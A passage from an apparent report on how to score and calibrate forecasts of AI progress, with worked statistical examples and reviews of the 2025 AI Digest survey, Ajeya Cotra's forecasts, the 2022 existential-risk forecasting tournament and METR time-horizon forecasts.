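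Tests of AI forecasters have a related problem. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The question could not resolve YES before 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can use the date to deduce that the answer is NO. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way.

Lehmann and Paleka et al. both recommend essentially the same remedy, which is to grade a question only once its scheduled date has passed, even if the answer has been known for years. This means a long wait for scores. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed its own forecasts, only 743 of 2,850 had come due and received a score.

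To review forecasts before the period ends, the scorer can work out what each one implied about the time so far. If the risk is constant, a credence of 50% over two years implies 29% for the first year. The scorer can then compare 29% with what happened on all 100 questions, counting the 71 unresolved ones as "not yet". But a constant risk is a poor assumption for a threshold that a trend will reach late in the period. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters from the start how likely the event is in each part of the period.

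### Scoring forecasts of when something will happen

A forecast of this kind is a curve F(t), the probability that the event will have happened by time t. Statisticians call the data right-censored if, for some events, they know only that nothing had happened by a cutoff. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show how to score such forecasts fairly. If x is the time of the event and τ is the cutoff, the score is the CRPS from the previous section, stopped at the cutoff:

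∫ (F(t) − 1[x ≤ t])² dt from 0 to τ

The scorer can calculate it for unresolved events too, because it depends only on what had happened by the cutoff.

Taggart and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated products. Each product lasted for the sum of three random periods, which averaged three months, two months and one month. The best of five imaginary forecasters knew the first two periods exactly and the correct distribution of the third. A pessimist also knew the first two exactly but expected the third to be half its true average length. An optimist expected it to be three times its true average length. The other two forecasters knew less but used what they knew correctly.

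| Scoring method (lower is better) | Best forecaster | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRPS, after every product has failed | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| Full CRPS, only products that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| CRPS up to 6 months, all products | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| CRPS up to 12 months, all products | 0.479 | 0.558 |

About 21% of the products failed within four months, and scoring only those put the pessimist first. Products that fail early tend to have had a short third period, which is what the pessimist always predicts. Including the unresolved cases restored the right order, but the way they are included matters. An existing score that uses the whole curve for resolved cases, but only the part before the cutoff for unresolved ones, also ranked the pessimist first.

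The cutoff still affects the ranking of forecasters who are flawed in different ways. With a six-month cutoff, the optimist beat the forecaster who knew only the first period, but with a twelve-month cutoff, the optimist lost. The scorer should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing the results.

The same approach works for a median date. The scorer replaces any date after the cutoff, whether forecast or actual, with the cutoff itself and then applies the pinball loss. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. If it hasn't arrived by a cutoff of 1 January 2029, Lifland's loss is 0 and Kokotajlo's is half of 14 months, or 7 months. If it arrives in November 2027, Kokotajlo's loss is 0 and Lifland's is 7 months. Taggart and colleagues prove that no such method exists for a mean date, because the mean depends on how long after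 the cutoff the late arrivals come, which the scorer can't observe.

### A schedule for one person

Someone who keeps their own record doesn't need daily scores. For one-year questions, a monthly routine is enough:

1. On the day a question opens, write down its scheduled date and a first credence. If the event could happen at any time, also write down credences that it will have happened by the end of March, June and September.
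2. On the first of each month, write down the current credence, even if it hasn't changed.
3. If the question resolves early, enter a Brier score of 0 for each remaining month, but keep the question out of the overall record until its scheduled date.
4. On the scheduled date, calculate the Brier score of the first credence and the average of the twelve monthly scores.
5. At the end of each quarter, score that quarter's credence from step 1 on every question that has one, including those that have already resolved. The outcome is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't.
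6. If a question is annulled, delete all its scores.

Suppose the credences that the event will happen by the end of each quarter are 5%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and it happens in August. The quarterly scores are 0.0025, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.14. The first two are available by the end of June, long before the final deadline. But one event settles all four, so they should count as one question in the record. On a question that runs to its deadline, the difference between the two scores in step 4 measures how much the revisions helped. In the opening example, it is 0.49 − 0.37, or 0.12.

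## How can one tell whether a forecaster is well calibrated?

By the usual definition, given in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they call 30% likely happen, and the same holds for every other probability they use. This definition doesn't require anyone to know the "true" probability of any single event.

The definition also covers ranges. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 60% of their ranges from the 20th to the 80th percentile, like Cotra's for the time horizon, should contain the outcome. Dawid reports that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. But they forecast every day, while a person who follows AI may have only forty resolved questions after several years.

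### A record of forty forecasts

Suppose someone has answered forty questions using only four credences. All the numbers are invented.

| Credence | Questions | Resolved YES | Frequency of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 30% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

A reliability diagram plots credences (the first column) on the horizontal axis and frequencies (the last column) on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In this record the 90% point is on the diagonal and the other three are above it, so events happened more often than the forecaster expected. An overconfident forecaster's points would instead be above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

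The average Brier score of the record is 0.18. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split this score into three parts, which in this report's terms are calibration error, discrimination and outcome uncertainty. Let p be the credence in a group of questions, f the frequency of YES in that group, and f̄ the frequency of YES in the whole record. Then

calibration error = average of (f − p)²
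discrimination = average of (f − f̄)²
outcome uncertainty = f̄(1 − f̄)
Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

where each group counts in proportion to its number of questions. Here 24 of the 40 questions resolved YES, so f̄ is 0.6.

| Credence | Frequency | (f − p)² | (f − 0.6)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
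| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.015 | 0.075 |

Outcome uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and 0.015 − 0.075 + 0.24 = 0.18.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an easier way to understand the three parts, as differences between the scores of three forecasters. The real forecaster scored 0.18. Somebody who said 60% every time would have scored 0.24. Somebody who sorted the questions into the same four groups as the real forecaster but gave each group its actual frequency (20%, 50%, 80% and 90%) would have scored 0.165. Calibration error is the amount that giving the groups the wrong probabilities added to the score, 0.18 − 0.165 = 0.015. Discrimination is the amount that sorting the questions could have lowered it with the right probabilities, 0.24 − 0.165 = 0.075.

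Most of this forecaster's skill is therefore in discrimination, which means separating events that will happen from those that won't. This is the more valuable skill because, as Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistical correction can always repair calibration afterwards but cannot improve discrimination.

### How little a short record proves

A perfectly calibrated forecaster with this set of credences should expect a calibration error of 0.015, so the error of 0.015 here isn't evidence of a fault. If ten events each have probability p, the squared difference between p and the fraction that happen averages p(1 − p)/10. For the four credences this comes to 0.009, 0.021, 0.021 and 0.009, which average 0.015. Luck also inflates discrimination. With four groups of ten, credences unrelated to the outcomes would still show a discrimination of about 0.018.

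The hindsight score of 0.165 is too good for the same reason, since it comes from fitting the groups to outcomes that were partly luck. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* notes that splits like this one overstate what recalibration could achieve.

Even the worst point on the diagram is only weak evidence of poor calibration. If a forecaster gives ten questions a 30% chance each and those credences are exactly right, five or more will still resolve YES about 15% of the time.

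The standard error of a frequency gives a quick idea of the noise. For n unrelated questions with probability p it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a forecaster gives each of twenty questions a 70% probability, the standard error of the observed frequency of YES answers is √(0.21/20), or about 10 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 14 YES answers, but anything from 10 to 18, or 50% to 90%, would be unremarkable.

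Suppose that events a forecaster calls 70% likely really happen 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the credences are right, one needs about

[(1.96 · √0.21 + 0.84 · √0.16) / 0.10]² ≈ 150

questions, all at 70%. If the true frequency is 75%, the number rises to about 640. Somebody who answers twenty AI questions a year, at all sorts of credences, will never collect that many at a single one.

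### Testing the whole record at once

A test that uses every forecast wastes less of the data. The best known is due to the statistician David Spiegelhalter. If a credence p is right, its squared error has an average of p(1 − p) and a variance of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)². The test compares the Brier score B of N forecasts with the score the forecaster should have expected from their own credences:

z = (B − average of p(1 − p)) / √(sum of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² / N²)

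In the invented record, the expected score is 0.15 and the denominator is 0.034, so z = (0.18 − 0.15)/0.034, or 0.89. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score at least this badly about 19% of the time.

Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, applied the test to records this short, using sets of 18 to 73 forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. Passing the test with 18 forecasts rules out only very bad calibration.

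The test can also miss a gap between the average forecast and how often the event happens. The manual for *brier*, a command in the statistics program Stata, analyses a pundit's forecasts of twenty basketball games. The pundit gave the team an average chance of 48%, and it won 65% of the games. Yet z is −0.63, which means the pundit's Brier score was slightly better than the forecasts implied.

The reason is visible when the top of the fraction is rewritten. With x for the outcome, coded 1 or 0, it equals the average of

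(x − p)(1 − 2p)

In Spiegelhalter's test, a YES on a question at 20% adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the numerator of z. A YES at 80% adds 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12, and a question at 50% adds nothing. If somebody's credences are too low everywhere, the errors below 50% raise z and the errors above 50% lower it. The test is therefore good at catching overconfidence but poor at catching credences that are all too low or all too high, which is the mistake people are most likely to make about the pace of AI.

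Counting catches a shift better. The credences in the invented record add up to 20, and 24 questions resolved YES. The variance of the count is the sum of p(1 − p), which is 6, so

z = (24 − 20)/√6 ≈ 1.6

The same calculation gives about 1.7 for the pundit. A forecaster with no bias would see a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Neither record establishes a bias, but both give some reason to look for one.

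### The choice of bins

Real forecasters give many different probabilities, such as 63% and 8%, so drawing a diagram requires grouping similar ones into bins. The choice of bins can greatly change the picture. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams look very different.

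Very narrow bins are useless for measuring calibration. If every credence in a record is different and has its own bin, the observed frequency in each bin is either 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that calibration error then equals the entire Brier score and discrimination equals outcome uncertainty, whatever the forecaster's ability.

Wide bins hide errors, and the three parts may no longer add up to the forecaster's score. Suppose the forty forecasts go into two bins, below and above 50%, with average credences of 20% and 80% and frequencies of 35% and 85%. Calibration error is now 0.0125 and discrimination is 0.0625, which gives a total of 0.19 instead of 0.18. Siegert explains that the totals differ because the calculation scores the bins' average credences instead of the credences the forecaster gave.

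Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend using the data to set the bins, assuming that events with higher credences happen at least as often as those with lower ones. The method starts with each credence in its own bin, in ascending order. It merges any bin that has a higher frequency than the next one up with that next bin, and repeats this until the frequencies never fall. Suppose six questions at 10%, 20%, 35%, 55%, 60% and 80% resolve NO, YES, NO, YES, NO and YES. The method merges 20% with 35% and 55% with 60%, and the frequencies become 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. Two analysts with the same record will always get the same diagram. With so few questions, the diagram is still crude, because the lowest and highest frequencies each depend on a single answer.

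To show how much of the pattern in a diagram could be luck, one can simulate the outcomes many times as if every credence were right, and shade the range where the points usually fall. Points outside the shaded range are evidence of poor calibration. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) describes a test that needs no bins. The test adds up the forecaster's errors in order of credence and checks whether the running total strays further from zero than chance would explain. In simulations, it was often substantially more powerful than the test it was compared with.

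### Questions that share a surprise

All the calculations so far assume that the questions are unrelated, and Dimitriadis and colleagues give the same caveat about their bands. But one surprise about the pace of AI can affect most of a year's answers at once, as in forecasting contests.

Suppose every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.2. That sounds weak. For two questions at 50%, it means that a YES on one should raise the credence on the other to 60%. But the effect on a record is severe. The variance of an average of n equally correlated results is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were unrelated, where r is the correlation. The record is therefore worth only

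n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated questions. For forty questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. Four hundred questions would be worth 4.95, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/r, which is 5. Detecting the difference between 70% and 80% took 150 unrelated questions, so a year-end survey with links this strong could never do it, however long it was.

In the invented record, events happened 10 percentage points more often than the forecaster expected. If the questions are unrelated, the standard error of that gap is 6 points. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, it rises to 18 points, and the gap is almost no evidence of poor calibration.

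Grouping the questions is a partial remedy. Two questions belong together if learning the answer to one would noticeably change the credence on the other, so all of Manifold's thresholds for METR's record form one group. The forecaster averages the errors (outcome minus credence) within each group and then treats each group as one observation. Suppose the forty questions form eight groups of five, with average errors of

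+46, +34, +26, +14, −2, −6, −14 and −18 percentage points

The mean is still +10. The standard deviation of the eight numbers is 23.6, so the standard error is 23.6/√8, or 8.3 points. With only eight observations, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, from about −10 to +30.

Counting each group of questions as one observation works only if the groups are unrelated. If the pace of AI progress affects all eight groups, each year counts as one group, and five years of forecasting give five observations of whether someone underestimates that pace.

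A forecaster can do nothing wrong and still look badly calibrated on questions about AI progress. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein's review, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), people with consistent probabilities should always expect to be well calibrated if they learn each answer before making the next forecast. If they don't, they should expect good calibration on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose ten questions will all resolve YES if progress is fast and NO if it is slow, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. The forecaster should give each question 50%, but the share that resolve YES will be either 0% or 100%.

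Dawid makes the same contrast with a weather forecaster who issues a whole year's daily forecasts on 31 December and then retires. Many AI forecasters do roughly this every January. They would learn far more about their calibration from a series of short questions, each opened after the previous one resolved. A forecaster who has just seen a surprisingly strong model can adjust the next forecast, so if the credences are right, the errors are uncorrelated even though the events are linked. Twelve such monthly questions could provide nearly as much information about bias as twelve independent observations, while twelve questions that all resolve on 31 December may provide only as much as two or three.

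A single year of results can still provide some evidence of discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's credences separate events that happen from those that don't. A surprise in the pace of AI progress shifts most answers in the same direction, but it has less effect on which events happen. If progress was fast, one can check whether it occurred in the areas where the forecaster gave the highest credences. Questions about different thresholds on the same measure don't help with this, because everyone knows that a record must pass 20 hours before it passes 40.

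### Calibration without knowledge

Good calibration is easy to achieve. Dawid points out that a weather forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. A third forecaster says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. This forecaster has a calibration error of 1/16 but is still far more useful than the second.

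A better forecaster can look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues describe a hundred questions, one for each cardinal who might become pope. A forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the favourites wins, so the outcomes given 10% happened 20% of the time, and this forecaster looks worse calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

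A forecaster who always reports the base rate will be well calibrated, but has to know the base rate to do this. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be sure of good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

The forecaster has to choose partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent who could predict every forecast could ruin the calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry the rest of the time. One simple method that works uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Each day the forecaster looks up how often it has rained after each number. If some number matches its frequency so far, or is still unused, the forecaster chooses that number. If there is no such number, there must be two neighbours of which the lower has been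 too low and the higher too high, because 0% can't have been too high and 100% can't have been too low. If these are 40% and 50%, the forecaster picks between them at random. Rain would make the record at 40% worse if the forecaster had picked 40%, and the record at 50% better if the forecaster had picked 50%. A dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds of picking each number, the two effects nearly cancel on average.

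This trick works only if the forecaster learns the outcome after every forecast, so it wouldn't work on a survey whose questions all resolve in December. But it establishes the principle that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from a procedure that contains no information, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Calibeating Made Simple*. A claim to be "well calibrated" should therefore come with a discrimination figure or a comparison of Brier scores on the same questions.

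### Calibeating

Calibration is of little use without knowledge. Foster and Hart asked whether a knowledgeable but badly calibrated forecaster can become calibrated without losing any expertise. This is easy in hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the forecaster can change every 70% to 40%. The days are still sorted into the same groups, and the Brier score improves by exactly the calibration error. Foster and Hart call an improvement of at least that size "calibeating", and proved that a forecaster can achieve it in the long run without hindsight by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast.

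"In the long run" matters a great deal here. For somebody who uses k different credences, the corrected Brier score after t questions can exceed the hindsight score by at most

k(ln t + 1)/t

With four credences and forty questions, this limit is 0.47, nearly double the score of someone who says 50% every time. It takes about 2,300 questions for the limit to fall below 0.015, the most that correction could have gained in the invented record. The limit describes the worst case, but the rule does make extreme corrections at first. The second time a forecaster says 30%, the rule replaces it with 0% or 100%, depending on how the first question given 30% turned out.

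Suppose a forecaster gave 30% to each of ten questions and five resolved YES. Correcting to the observed frequency would change the next 30% to 50%. A cautious forecaster can make a smaller correction by adding imaginary questions on which they were perfectly calibrated. Adding ten at 30%, of which three resolved YES, gives (3 + 5)/(10 + 10), so the next 30% becomes 40%. The number of imaginary questions is a matter of judgment, but someone with a good reason to trust their first credences should use more.

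The original proofs dealt mainly with the Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines which results also hold under other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties. If a forecaster's calibration error approaches zero under the Brier score, it also approaches zero under all these other rules. Calibeating does not always carry over. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under another proper rule. Discrimination depends on how a rule scores different ways of sorting questions, and two rules can rank those ways differently.

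The proposed remedy is to sort questions by both the original and the corrected forecast, and to match the score that this finer sorting would give in hindsight. The simple rule of using past frequencies also works for any proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast. These results don't cover the log score, because its penalty has no limit.

Chen and colleagues found that, for the Brier and log scores, no method can make the total extra penalty grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of questions, so the long wait is not a defect of the simple rule. They also showed how to calibeat several forecasters at once. The penalty this adds grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, so including many adds little.

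### What to write down

Checking calibration requires a log in which the forecaster records the date, the full wording of the question with its resolution criteria, the credence and the main reasons for it. Every revision needs its own dated line, because overwriting an old number erases what the forecaster thought at the time. It also helps to note the crowd's credence, if there is one, and the group of linked questions the question belongs to. The groups should be set before anyone knows the answers.

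The reasons written down with a credence can be short, such as "Record doubles every six months from 5 hours; METR will probably publish by December." If the answer is NO, the forecaster can later see whether the growth rate was wrong or METR published nothing. Those mistakes call for different corrections, and the forecaster couldn't tell them apart from the credence alone.

Choosing one's own questions distorts a record even if every credence is honest. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that scoring rules ignore which questions a person chose to answer. If the invented forecaster adds forty questions about things that obviously won't happen, says 1% each time, and none of them happens, the forecaster's average score will improve because the added questions were easy.

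| | Original 40 | With 40 easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Discrimination | 0.075 | 0.128 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Every figure improves and the Brier score halves, although the forecaster has shown no new skill. Splitting the score doesn't solve the problem, because distinguishing impossible events from uncertain ones counts as discrimination. The best protection is to answer every question on a list that somebody else wrote, such as the AI Digest survey, and to compare scores with others who answered it.

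Leaving questions out after their outcomes are known can distort a calibration check, because one could keep only the events that didn't happen. Dawid allows almost any way of choosing which forecasts to check, as long as the choice of each one uses only information from before its outcome. Under that condition, a forecaster with consistent probabilities should expect their average credence to agree with the frequency of the events in any long enough selection.

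Checking calibration on chosen subsets of questions is a tougher test than a reliability diagram. A forecaster can check the questions about benchmarks, for example, or those on which they disagreed with the market by more than 20 points. Someone whose overall calibration is excellent may still give probabilities that are much too low on benchmarks and much too high on regulation. But if they check twenty subsets, one will probably look significant at the 5% level by luck, so it's best to name two or three in advance.

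### Correcting for past error

Suppose the log shows that events happen more often than the forecaster expects. Should the next credence be higher?

Dawid found a problem with adjusting forecasts to correct for past miscalibration. Someone who learns each answer before making the next forecast, and whose probabilities are fully consistent, has already used everything they know, including their past mistakes. If they think 30% should become 40%, their credence was already 40%. Dawid proved that such a person must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however strong the evidence against it. He took this as a difficulty for the theory, since no realistic forecaster is that sure.

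In practice, people don't use everything they know when they first estimate a probability. It is better to treat that first number as an estimate that may be off, and their credence as the probability they arrive at after allowing for the possible error.

The correction should be smaller than the past error, because part of that error was luck. If s is the standard error of the average error and b is the typical size of bias the forecaster would have expected before looking, the share to correct is

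b² / (b² + s²)

With the eight groups, s is 8.3 points. If b is 5 points, the share of the average error to correct is 25/(25 + 69), or about a quarter. An average error of 10 points then justifies a correction of about 2.7 points. If the pace of AI links all forty questions and s is 18, the correction shrinks to 0.7 points, which is not worth making.

Multiplying the odds can't push a credence past 100%, whereas adding the same number of points to every credence would push some past it. In the invented record, multiplying all the odds by 1.2 raises the average credence by 2.7 points. It turns 10% into 12%, 50% into 55% and 90% into 92%.

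A correction makes most sense when the error has recurred in several unrelated groups or years and the reasons in the log suggest a common cause. It makes no sense if the forecaster has already dealt with the cause. Cotra's switch to a faster growth rate in March already raised her forecasts, so multiplying the odds as well would have corrected the same mistake twice.

Forecasters who adjust their credences should record both the initial and the corrected number, because scoring the two separately on later questions is the only way to find out whether the correction helps.

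## How have forecasters of AI progress done so far?

AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked people to forecast eleven things: scores on five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem. It had 421 respondents. Epoch AI lists the median forecast for each of the seven numerical questions alongside the actual result.

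| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
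| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The crowd was almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It expected the SWE-bench Verified score to rise by 16 percentage points, but it rose by 9. It expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points, but it rose by 47. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench miss, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some cited the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

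Some of the starting values above include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced after some people had answered. The median combines forecasts made before and after the announcement. The FrontierMath score was 2% before o3 and 24% after it, so a forecast of 40% was bold for an early respondent but fairly ordinary for a late one.

These seven results test the crowd's median forecasts, not anyone's calibration, because a crowd can have a good median even if every member is far too confident. If the medians were good, each outcome would be as likely to land above its median as below. Five of the seven landed above. If the questions were unrelated, five or more would do so by luck 23% of the time, and the chance is higher here because scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together. The outcomes on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were also so close to the medians that a slightly different test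 could have put them on the other side. The RE-Bench result, for example, comes from one model on five of the benchmark's seven problems.

### Risk ratings and revenue

The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings do test probabilities. The median respondent gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without human control) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. But if the questions were unrelated, the medians implied a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise, which isn't a remarkable surprise. And they were clearly related, because one company decided all three under one policy. (The fourth question was annulled when OpenAI dropped the category.)

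The weapons question could resolve YES if a model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated the second, which was enough to raise the rating.

The largest forecasting error was on revenue, and nearly half of it came from an outdated starting value. The survey gave combined annualized revenue as $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct starting value would have given about $22 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold from the correct value, so forecasters also underestimated growth, but by much less than it appears from the raw numbers.

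The respondents were an unusual group, recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their revenue forecasts were far too low, although one might expect people with these views to overestimate a single year's progress. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

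### Cotra's year

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. On Planned Obsolescence, she graded the forecasts she had registered on 13 December 2024 and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, overestimating all of them except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She also somewhat overestimated public concern about technology, did fine on OpenAI's risk ratings, and "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion.

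She first thought she had misread that question, because the survey had asked for December's revenue times twelve and $17 billion was very close to the three companies' total revenue for 2025. Then she realized that she must have multiplied the survey's starting value by a growth factor, so misreading the question would have made no difference. With the later starting value of $6.4 billion, the same factor would have given about $24 billion.

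Cotra noted that people are conventionally thought to underestimate benchmarks and overestimate real-world usefulness, and that she did the opposite. Her errors also differed from those of the crowd, whose median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close or too low. Her third place is good evidence that she did better than most respondents that year. It is weaker evidence that she is the third best forecaster among them, because with 421 people and only ten scored questions, luck will have decided many of the top places.

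Part of Cotra's forecast for 2026 will test her calibration, which none of this does. She listed five tasks that AI probably would be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. She expected that AI wouldn't be able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, and *hurtling through 2026*, a later check of the predictions, reports nothing close to it. She also expected that it wouldn't be able to write a publishable paper for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science from scratch. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, so that prediction has very probably failed. At 80% confidence, she should expect about one failure in five. Ten predictions are still very few, and all of them depend on the pace of AI.

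### Forecasts made in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities both groups gave to four AI outcomes.

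| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups gave every one of these outcomes less than an even chance. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

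All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so they are not independent evidence that the experts understood AI better. If they were really a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor closer to the ratio between the groups' probabilities on one question, which is between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, which would be strong evidence, but this is valid only if the questions were unrelated.

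Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly the same accuracy. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a significant difference. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. These questions are more independent of one another than the eleven in the AI Digest survey, because a surprise about language models has little effect on the price of hydrogen.

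The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and that simple rules do well on both kinds. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

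The same people who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. So the participants did not generally underestimate new technology, and adjusting all their technology forecasts toward faster progress to correct the AI errors would have made the climate errors worse.

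People's short-run accuracy was also nearly uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. Because of this, and because the two groups in the AI Digest survey had similar scores, a good record over one to three years doesn't yet help much in deciding whom to believe about 2040.

### The 80% horizon at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel regularly. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Mythos preview passed the public's median while the survey was still open, so that median was too low unless METR withdraws its measurement.

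It is less clear whether the experts' forecasts were too low. Their median of 3.4 hours could turn out to be about right or too low by a factor of four. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours at 50% success, and a forecaster can only roughly convert that figure to 80% success. In April the records were 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight. At that ratio, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to 3.4 hours at 80%, which matches the experts' median. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of about four, which would give nearly 7 hours. If the 80% record has doubled every 3.6 months since 8 May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December.

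METR will settle all three medians with the same figure, so they provide only one observation of the panel's accuracy.

Answers to another question on the survey give more reason to suspect that the panel is too cautious. Asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the horizon grows from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours some time in 2030, it doubles 1.2 times, or once every 29 to 39 months. That is at least four times slower than METR's long-run trend of one doubling about every seven months. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, and some respondents may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. But a forecaster who noticed that their answers implied such a slowdown should have kept them only if they had a very good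 reason to expect it.

The panel has become more bullish in one respect, AI's likely impact by 2040, which it rated on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Nobody can score these ratings for many years.

### Professionals against AI forecasters

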